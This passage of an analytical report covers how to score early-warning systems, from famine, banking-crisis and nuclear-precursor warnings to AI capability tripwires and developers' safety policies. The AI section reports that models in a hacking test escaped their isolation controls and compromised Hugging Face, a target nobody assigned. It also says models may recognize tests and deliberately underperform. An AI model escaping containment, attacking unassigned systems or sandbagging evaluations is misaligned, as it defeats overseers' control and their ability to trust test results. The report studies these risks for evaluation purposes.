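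If FEWS NET projects an emergency and donors send enough food to keep the area one phase better, the validation counts the forecast as too pessimistic. FEWS NET partly solves this problem by including planned aid in its projections and marking areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without it. Most warning systems never state such a counterfactual before or during the event. Evaluators can't check the counterfactual directly, but they can compare marked areas where the planned aid arrived with marked areas where it did not.

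Somalia provides a rough version of that comparison. Warnings began in August 2010, but donors did little until the UN declared a famine on 20 July 2011. Epidemiologists later estimated about 258,000 excess deaths. In January 2017, FEWS NET warned that famine was possible again. Donors reacted within weeks, aid reached more than three million people a month, and the UN declared no famine. If the event being scored is a declared famine, the warnings before the 2011 famine count as hits and the 2017 warning counts as a false alarm.

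A later estimate put the excess deaths in Somalia in 2017 and 2018 at about 44,700. Judged by deaths instead of famine declarations, the 2017 warning was clearly not a false alarm in any ordinary sense. Deaths were 83% lower than in 2011, but the response to the warning was not the only cause. In 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much more of the south and had banned many aid agencies, and US counterterrorism rules discouraged others from working there. In 2017 agencies could reach more people, and families could more easily reach towns where there was help. Comparing these two droughts isn't enough to separate the effect of the response from the effect of better access.

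The potentially prevented cases method would help more. An evaluator could use earlier droughts and the food, price and rainfall data available in January 2017 to estimate how many people would have died without aid, then compare that estimate with the actual toll. The estimate would depend heavily on the 2011 drought, the only recent one in Somalia with such a late response.

### Bank capital buffers

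When a warning system signals that credit is growing too fast, regulators can make banks hold more capital or limit risky loans. If no crisis follows, the warning counts as a false alarm, even if those measures prevented the crisis. Hong Kong's 2017 warning counts as false because no crisis followed, but its regulator raised the countercyclical buffer in steps, from 1.25% of banks' risk-weighted assets in 2017 to 2.5% in 2019.

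Comparing countries just above and below the threshold doesn't work well here, because the credit gap is only a guide and countries above the threshold often leave the buffer unchanged. Randomizing isn't possible either, so the remaining option is to model the response.

In *Macroprudential Policies, Economic Growth and Banking Crises*, Belkhir, Ben Naceur and colleagues estimated the chance of a banking crisis in 121 countries from 2000 to 2017. They based their estimates on the previous year's economic growth, public debt, trade and other conditions, and on an index of how many tools each country used to keep its financial system stable, including lending limits and buffers. They used a second equation to estimate the effect of the same tools on growth, because weak growth can itself lead to a crisis.

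One more point on the index lowered the chance of a crisis by 7.29 percentage points on average and cut economic growth by 0.24 points. Over time, the direct benefit outweighed the harm done through slower growth. If only one year's lost growth is counted, a new tool would be worthwhile under the cost-loss rule when a crisis costs more than about 3.3% of GDP (0.24 / 0.0729), which most systemic crises do.

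The estimate of 7.29 percentage points is hard to accept for a typical country. A country with one crisis every 25 years has a yearly risk of 4%, which can't fall by seven points. The estimate may be this high partly because the model gives each country its own baseline risk, so countries that had no crises contribute almost nothing to it.

Regulators tighten the rules when they are worried, which makes the rules look less effective than they are. Capable regulators may also use more tools and have fewer crises for other reasons, which makes the tools look more effective than they are. Using the previous year's policy and a separate baseline for each country removes some of this distortion, but not the part that arises when worried regulators act on information that isn't in the model.

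With a model that links policy to the chance of a crisis, an evaluator could set the policy index back to its level before an alarm and recalculate that chance. The alarm would then count as a fraction of a hit instead of a false alarm. But crisis models usually depend on credit and growth, much like the warnings they are used to judge. If credit booms were less dangerous than economists believe, both the alarm and the model would overstate the risk, and the alarm would score too high.

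The type of response to a warning affects how badly the system's record is distorted. Limits on mortgage lending work mainly by stopping the boom, so they can prevent the crisis that would have proved the warning right. Capital buffers also slow lending somewhat, but their main purpose is to let banks absorb losses when a crisis comes. Belkhir and colleagues cite research on a similar tool that Spain introduced in 2000, which made banks set aside money in good years to cover future losses. It reduced lending somewhat during the boom and softened the credit crunch afterwards, but it did not prevent Spain's banking crisis, so the country's very large credit gap still counts as a correct warning.

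## Using simulations, near misses and short-range forecasts in place of missing disasters

In Spain's banking crisis, evaluators could compare the warning with what happened. But some hazards have never struck, or have not struck since anyone began watching for them. For these, evaluators have to plant artificial events in real data, study near misses, or check forecasters on questions that resolve within a few years. Each method tests part of what a real disaster would test, and evaluators have to assume that the rest would go well.

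### Planted outbreaks

China has an automated system that compares each county's newly reported cases of a disease with past years and texts local health staff when the count is high. For common diseases, it looks at the same week of the year and the two weeks on either side of it in each of the previous five years, which gives 25 past counts. The system sends an alarm if the new count exceeds a chosen percentile of those 25. The national health agency, China CDC, recommends the 80th percentile.

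Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, looked for better thresholds for six diseases in the Songjiang district of Shanghai. They tried 12 percentiles on 2014 data and chose the ones whose alarms best matched a reference rule, which marks an outbreak in any week when cases are more than two standard deviations above the average of the previous five years. The last column gives Peirce's score, calculated by treating the weeks marked by the reference rule as real outbreaks.

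| Disease | Recommended percentile | Chosen percentile | Peirce's score in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumps | 80th | 80th | 0.96 |
| Chickenpox | 80th | 75th | 0.90 |
| Influenza | 80th | 75th | 0.64 |
| Scarlet fever | 80th | 80th | 0.55 |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 80th | 75th | 0.33 |
| Rubella | 80th | 45th | 0.12 |

Some of these choices rest on very little evidence. Only one week of 2014 counted as a chickenpox outbreak under the reference rule, and the 75th percentile was chosen over the 80th because it caught that week and the 80th did not. The rubella threshold raised an alarm in 21 of the year's 52 weeks but caught only three of the six outbreak weeks.

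For the main test, the researchers used one real outbreak of each disease, confirmed by field investigators. They multiplied its daily case counts by 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 and added the results to the real data for 2015, with a new outbreak starting on the first day of each month. This gave 288 planted outbreaks, covering six diseases, four sizes and twelve months.

The chosen and recommended thresholds both caught almost all of the outbreaks. The chosen thresholds caught more only for chickenpox at half size and for hand, foot and mouth disease at actual and double size. They also detected outbreaks sooner but raised more false alarms. For chickenpox, they were two days faster at half size and half a day faster at triple size.

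Wang and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds locally, but their test supports this less than it seems to, because each threshold they chose was the same as the recommended one or lower. An alarm with a lower threshold goes off whenever one with a higher threshold would, so it could not have detected fewer outbreaks or detected them later. How many extra false alarms the earlier detection was worth depends on the harm a delay causes and the expense of investigating false alarms. They suggest lower thresholds for dangerous diseases that doctors can treat, and higher ones for mild diseases that are expensive to investigate.

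The 288 outbreaks are also weaker evidence than 288 independent tests would be, because they are copies of six outbreaks placed in a single year. If a system caught all 288, the rule of three would put its hit rate at about 99% or higher. Counted as six tests, a perfect result is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 54%. Multiplying an outbreak by three also assumes that a large outbreak has the same shape and length as a small one.

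A more serious limit is that planted cases enter the data already diagnosed and reported. The test therefore covers only the statistical step, but the most common obstacle to detection in the 7-1-7 reviews was that health workers did not suspect the disease. For nine of the gravest diseases, including plague, SARS and unexplained pneumonia, the Chinese system usually sends an alarm after a single reported case. Planting such a case would set off the alarm but would not show whether a doctor would have reported a real one.

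### Near misses and accident precursors

Near misses avoid this problem because they involve real people and equipment. The close-call category discussed earlier records only that an event nearly happened, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each incident at a nuclear power plant came to an accident. An expert committee urged the NRC to study such "precursors" in 1978, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

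The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two measures. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. If equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. An incident usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

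Analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures leading to core damage. They give whatever failed a failure probability of 1 and everything else its usual probability, including equipment that worked during the event. They multiply the probabilities within each combination, then add the results to get the conditional probability of core damage.

On 10 August 2020 a violent windstorm hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. According to NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021), the staff began hourly checks of the emergency diesel generators at 11:38, after a severe weather watch. At 12:49 the plant lost outside power, and the reactor shut down. Both diesel generators supplied the safety systems until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, and operators bypassed the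 strainer.

The analysts treated the loss of power and the clogged strainer as certain, and estimated the probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250. In the most likely route, which made up about 35% of that total, both diesel generators fail, the two steam-driven pumps that can feed the reactor without them also fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. The analysts then varied their assumptions one at a time.

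| Assumption | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,250 |
| The plant has no portable backup equipment | 1 in 130 |
| Staff are five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable equipment | 1 in 530 |
| The diesel generator with the bypassed strainer is twice as likely to stop running | 1 in 670 |
| Portable equipment is ten times as likely to fail as permanent equipment | 1 in 830 |

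Nobody used the portable equipment that day. The staff discussed moving it into position after the storm and decided against it. The estimate is ten times lower because of equipment that the storm did not test. The analysts had no settled failure rates for that equipment and only placeholder figures for human error.

The main objection to precursor scores is that they are calculated from the plant model, which is what the evaluator is trying to test. If the model omits some way for the diesel generators and the pumps to fail together, an incident that could have led to that failure gets a low score, which then looks like evidence of safety. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those risks separately. Yet the highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors is for a fire that an engineer started while using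 a candle to check for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which scored 40%.

The NRC can partly answer the objection because each incident also exposes gaps in the model. The Duane Arnold model left out the possibility that operators could bypass a clogged strainer, so the analysts added it. Analysts can use near misses to correct a model in this way, but only for the kinds of trouble that have already occurred.

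The scores can also be checked roughly against accidents. If they are right, their sum is the number of accidents to expect. The significant precursors since 1973 add up to about 1.0, and US plants have had one core damage accident in that time, at Three Mile Island, which the NRC leaves off the list. This agreement is weak evidence, because one accident is compatible with any expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. Browns Ferry and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California also together account for 0.7 of the total. The significant precursors since 1980 add up to only 0.06, so there would have been a 54% chance of no accident since then even if the true risk had been ten times as high.

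Precursors are more useful for spotting trends, because there are many more of them than accidents. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts ten for 2024 and 74 for the decade, with no statistically significant trend, and concludes that oversight remains effective. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk, so the risk may not be steady even if the number of precursors is. Counts of a particular failure depend less on the model. Sixteen precursors from 2022 to 2024 involved diesel generator failures, equaling the program's record for a three-year period. This matters because Duane Arnold depended on its diesel generators for a day.

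### Short-range forecasts

Plant engineers have a model they can debate, but for risks such as engineered pandemics or human extinction, governments often have only the judgment of forecasters. Nobody can check these long-range estimates for decades, so one option is to trust the people who do best on questions that resolve soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 it asked 169 people for forecasts about threats to humanity, some for the next few years and some as far ahead as 2100. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

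Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI and were too optimistic about climate technology. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. For one of the four, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters expected devices that take carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

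Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

The most important result for judging long-range warnings is that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Their short-range scores would therefore not help an official decide whether to believe the more worried forecasters or the calmer ones.

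With only 38 questions, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, and the four AI questions were closely linked, since faster progress than expected would make all four forecasts worse. A more serious problem is that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the simple rules did so well. Short-range scoring of this kind rewards people for expecting things to go on as before, so a forecaster who always expects this will score well every year until a catastrophe happens.

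Short-range forecasts can also fail just when a warning matters. At the National Academies workshop where Jeffrey Love discussed magnetic storms, the epidemic modeler Madhav Marathe reported that his team's four-week COVID-19 forecasts had done reasonably well, except when cases suddenly rose. The team had no real outcomes against which to check its longer-range scenarios.

Accuracy across a large set of forecasts may not carry over to the subjects that matter most. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

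People already rely on short-range forecasting skill as evidence of long-range skill. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several AI models estimate the probability of various catastrophes every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) justifies this partly by the best models' accuracy, which approaches that of superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but he thinks researchers still have to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. The institute's own tournament is a reason for caution, because even human forecasters' short-range accuracy did not predict their views on catastrophe.

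### How much a good result should count

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare the three substitutes. Suppose an official thinks a system is equally likely to catch or miss the first real catastrophe. The chances in the second and third columns are rough guesses, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Test | Chance of a good result if the system would catch the real event | Chance if it would miss it | Confidence after a good result | Confidence after a bad result |
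|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted events | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Real near misses | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Short-range forecasts | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

Planted events are better for rejecting warning systems than for approving them. A system can find an outbreak planted in its data and still miss a new epidemic because doctors don't recognize the disease, so passing raises confidence only a little. Failing lowers it much more, because a system that can't find an outbreak in data someone has already collected is unlikely to find a real one. The same is true of staged tests of AI models.

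Near misses deserve the most weight, provided that the system is credited for a warning issued before the event. The weather watch at Duane Arnold came 71 minutes before the plant lost power, and checking that doesn't require a model of the reactor. A model is needed only to decide how much that near miss should count relative to others. Near misses are weaker evidence about hazards unlike any that have nearly happened, and about human adversaries, who may change their plans after a failed attempt.

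The short-range row may even be too favorable, since the tournament showed no relationship. Forecasters' records still help in deciding whom to ask about next year.

Repeating a test helps only if the new result could expose a different fault. Planting another 288 outbreaks would barely change the 61%, because a system that depends on doctors recognizing the disease would pass again for the same reason. Ten near misses with ten different causes would provide much more information, but a country may wait decades for them.

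## Tripwires for AI risks and what can be scored about them

Companies that build advanced AI models worry about disasters that have never happened, such as an epidemic started by an amateur with a chatbot's help. They have no past cases to score warnings against, so many have relied on tripwires since 2023. A tripwire is a capability or event, named in advance, that obliges a developer or government to take specified measures. The indicator is what a model can do in a test. An alarm therefore assumes both that the model has the capability and that the capability would lead to harm if nobody acted. Later tests can check whether the model had the capability, but only outcomes can show whether it leads to harm.

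### How a tripwire works

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls the promise behind a tripwire an "if-then commitment". The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying the model if necessary.

The primer's main example starts from a threat model, a route by which an AI model could cause a disaster. Here the model acts as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people can build one. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do this may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only if terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. If it can't meet both conditions,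 it should neither release nor keep the model.

Testing for the capability is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give amateurs a laboratory and the model, then see whether they built weapons more often than a control group did, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can substitute a harmless germ, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most tests set much easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these tasks probably can't help anyone build a weapon, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

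Developers also set the alarm below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. Google DeepMind calls its dangerous levels "critical capability levels", and its early warning evaluations should trigger an alert if a model could reach one before the next round of tests. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. If safeguards aren't ready when an alert comes, the company's framework, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, allows it either to put the model on hold or to add protocols such as more precise tests, so an alert may lead only to another test.

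The planners on the Jamuna lowered their flood trigger by 15 centimeters to allow for forecast error. The margin on an AI alert threshold also has to allow for the speed of progress. Suppose a model's test score rises by 5 points a month, the critical level is 80, and the developer tests every four months. An alert threshold of 60 is enough, because a model that scores 59 will reach only 79 by the next test. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, that model will reach 99 by the next test, having passed the critical level about two months earlier.

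Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

- It belongs to a plausible threat model.
- Reducing the risk may take difficult measures, since developers can simply adopt easy ones straight away.
- Without those measures the damage could be very large, meaning a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
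- Its description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so.
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

In principle, the measures should follow the cost-loss rule and prevent more expected damage than they cost. If safeguards and delay cost $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, they are worthwhile once the disaster's probability exceeds 1%. But Karnofsky acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats, so both the loss and its probability are rough guesses.

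METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares what twelve developers promise in their published policies. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

| Element of the policy | Developers that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
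| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all seven elements. Nobody can score a policy that has no threshold, and if a threshold has no test schedule, there is no date by which the developer should have noticed that a model crossed it.

The comparison dates from December 2025, when Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0, OpenAI's at version 2 and Anthropic's at version 2.2. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

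### The main triggers so far

| Date | Developer | Threshold | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Significant help with weapons of mass destruction for people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | "Critical" cyberattack capability | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | The same | Judged that the model met it |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research progressing twice as fast because of AI | Expected it, without having observed it |

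Anthropic's trigger came in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon, but it could no longer show that the model was well short of that ability. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so Anthropic adopted the next level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a precaution. ASL-3 requires stronger barriers against misuse and security that groups without a state's resources are unlikely to break.

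OpenAI's trigger developed over 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

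On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release, with limits on who could use the model's strongest cyber abilities. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a rough indication of how much extra computing a response to an alarm can require.

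The threshold that Anthropic said it had met in November 2026 concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In a securities filing at the start of the month, the company said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. It did not claim to have observed enough acceleration from current models.

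These three capabilities resemble three of the six candidate tripwires that Karnofsky sketched in December 2024. The other candidates are help for state weapons programs, help for state hacking programs, and far cheaper mass persuasion.

### Did the test find the capability?

An evaluator can check a tripwire's results by retesting the same models with a harder test, much as doctors check a quick screening test against a slower, more reliable one. Limit evals are the natural choice for this harder test.

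The closest thing to such a check comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

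| OpenAI model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs that broke into Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 |

OpenAI's ratings agree with the results for all three models. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the morning after its evaluators reached their conclusion, nearly four months before AISI published. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts these results with April's, when the best model could finish only an attack on a small, weakly defended network. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported at the time.

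Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's success rate on Zero Energy at 74% or more, but they are weak evidence about its success on other networks. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. It also belonged to a simulated company, whereas OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

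Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another outside test, on real software and hardware, with less clear-cut results. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only approximate. On this evidence Astra is far more capable than its predecessor, but whether it qualifies as "Critical" depends on how hardened a target has to be to count.

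Models that set off no tripwire need retesting too. Suppose developers run a quick test on 20 models and it flags eight. A limit eval then finds that five of the eight have the capability. If nobody retests the other 12, the quick test appears to have caught every dangerous model. If a limit eval finds the capability in two of those 12, the quick test caught five of seven dangerous models, a hit rate of 71%. The results from Zero Energy cover one company's models, and the institute expects to test models from other developers later. Until then, nobody knows whether another company's model could have broken in without setting off a tripwire.

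Evaluators who retest a model also have to decide what counts as the date a capability appeared. People find better prompts and build better tools after a model's release, so the same model may fail a test in June and pass it in December. An evaluator should retest an old model twice, first with only the tools available at its release, to see whether the developer did its job, and then with the best current tools, to see whether the model was more dangerous than anyone knew.

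Capability tests can become less useful as models improve. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. A saturated test can still show that a model is highly capable, but evaluators can't use it to tell when a model crosses a higher threshold.

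Unlike a river, a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If a model deliberately underperforms, a test can miss a capability even if its designers chose the threshold well, and a retest with the same kind of task would miss it again.

### Did the capability come before harm?

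Only outcomes can settle whether an alarm was right, and none of the frameworks specifies how soon after an alarm a disaster should follow, so a year without a disaster never refutes the alarm. No disaster on the scale Karnofsky has in mind has happened yet, so an evaluator can only try to score alarms against smaller events.

One incident that could be scored is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI's own models, running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking abilities, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. This happened before August 2026 and did not involve Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The Critical tripwire had therefore not gone off, and the incident counts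 as a miss for it. OpenAI had treated a model as "High" in cyber capability since February, so the incident is a hit for that lower threshold, with a lead time of some months.

Neither score means much, because the damage was far below the severe harm that the thresholds concern. The incident is closer to a near miss at a nuclear plant. It also came out of the testing program, so the search for a dangerous capability helped cause it. Evaluators should count such incidents separately from harm in ordinary use. Otherwise, a company that tests more will seem to have more dangerous models.

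Cyberattacks by people provide a larger event to score against. CyberScoop (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. If that rating is the alarm, it can be scored as a hit with almost no lead time. If the alarm is the High rating in February, the lead time is seven months.

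The link is weak, because a rise like this could easily have happened even if no model had reached the Critical level. According to the NCSC, the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. OpenAI's threshold instead describes a model that invents new attacks on hardened systems. The actual attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

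There is also only one rise, and some cyber alarm was in force throughout the seven months before it, so a rise at any point in that time would have counted as a hit. Suppose a marked rise this autumn was 90% likely if advanced models were driving attacks, and 50% likely if they weren't, because attacks often rise anyway. Someone who had put the probability that models were driving attacks at 50% should now raise it to 64%.

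A monthly count of attacks that used previously unknown flaws would be better evidence. It would name the AI model involved wherever investigators could identify it. If such attacks jumped within months of attackers getting models that pass tests like Zero Energy, that would give the threshold some support. If attackers had such models for two years and mostly kept using old methods, the threat model would look wrong.

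Safeguards make tripwires harder to score, because they may prevent the harm that would show a tripwire was right. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests that use known tricks for getting around its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models whose weights anyone can download partly solve this problem, because users can remove their safeguards. When an open model matches Astra's results on capability tests, evaluators can compare the harm that follows with the harm from Astra. The comparison would be imperfect, because defenders will have had time to fix many of the software flaws by then.

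Lapses in safeguards might also help. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automated filters) that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. Even if the gap left the model completely open and no attack followed, the lapse couldn't show that the filters were unnecessary, because eleven months without an attack are compatible with a risk as high as 24% a month. The lapse does show that a tripwire can work while the response to it fails.

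### Alarms that nobody can show to be false

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both said they could not rule out a capability. These statements were about what each company knew at the time, so a later test showing that the model lacked the capability would not make them false.

Precaution is reasonable here because the cost-loss rule justifies acting on small probabilities. But if every alarm is precautionary, none is ever recorded as false in the two-by-two table, and outsiders can't tell a careful company from one that raises alarms to make its products look powerful.

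OpenAI's alarm became easier to score when the company followed it with a firm judgment that could have gone the other way. It would be simpler for developers to attach a probability to each alarm. Suppose a company gives each of ten models a 20% chance of having crossed a threshold. If that probability is correct, retesting should confirm about two. It would confirm none 11% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence that the company had exaggerated the chance. With 20 models, it would confirm none only about 1% of the time.

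Anthropic's November trigger is a forecast, which makes it easier to check than a failure to rule something out. If the company expects progress at twice the old rate, later data can show whether that happened. But the policy's wording, "observe or expect", sets no date by which the expected progress should arrive.

### A threshold in the middle of the estimates

The acceleration threshold shows how much can depend on a cutoff. Using internal data that Anthropic shared, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The geometric mean of 1.3 and 3 is 1.97, so in terms of ratios the threshold of 2 lies almost exactly in the middle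 of the range. An outsider with only these figures should think it about as likely as not that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that the threshold had already been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports from that August. The public report said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged that this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

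Both versions may be honest, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than it was. Publishing the estimate and its range would have avoided this, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 1.97 from 1.2.

Whether the warning was early or late also depends on when the models crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, the announcement of 10 November came almost four months late. If progress does not reach twice the old rate until next year, the announcement was early.

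### Thresholds that companies rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of the changes were fundamental. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The February 2026 version replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive justified the change by saying that it made little sense to hold back alone while competitors pressed ahead.

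Anthropic also changed what it measures. The May 2025 version defined dramatic acceleration by growth in effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods. The threshold was roughly thousandfold growth in one year, as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. The current threshold is instead based on how fast capabilities improve, so an evaluator can't convert a result under one definition into a result under the other.

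Opinion on the February change is divided. An Anthropic insider argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company always kept the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though people easily got the impression that the policy was binding. The critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. It describes the main change as the end of the promise not to release potentially unsafe models when someone else has done so first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, favors honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

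GovAI seems right about honesty, and a fixed threshold can turn out to be a bad one. But flexible responses make the record harder to score, because almost anything the company does may count as a response. With a binary rule, an evaluator can check whether the company stopped.

OpenAI has hardly changed its definition of Critical cyber capability since its first framework of December 2023, but it has changed the consequences of reaching that threshold. The first framework, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards, and release only of those that scored "medium" or below. Version 2, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards did so. It did not say whether they brought the model down to "medium", because the newer framework does not require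 it to.

### Retroactive if-then commitments

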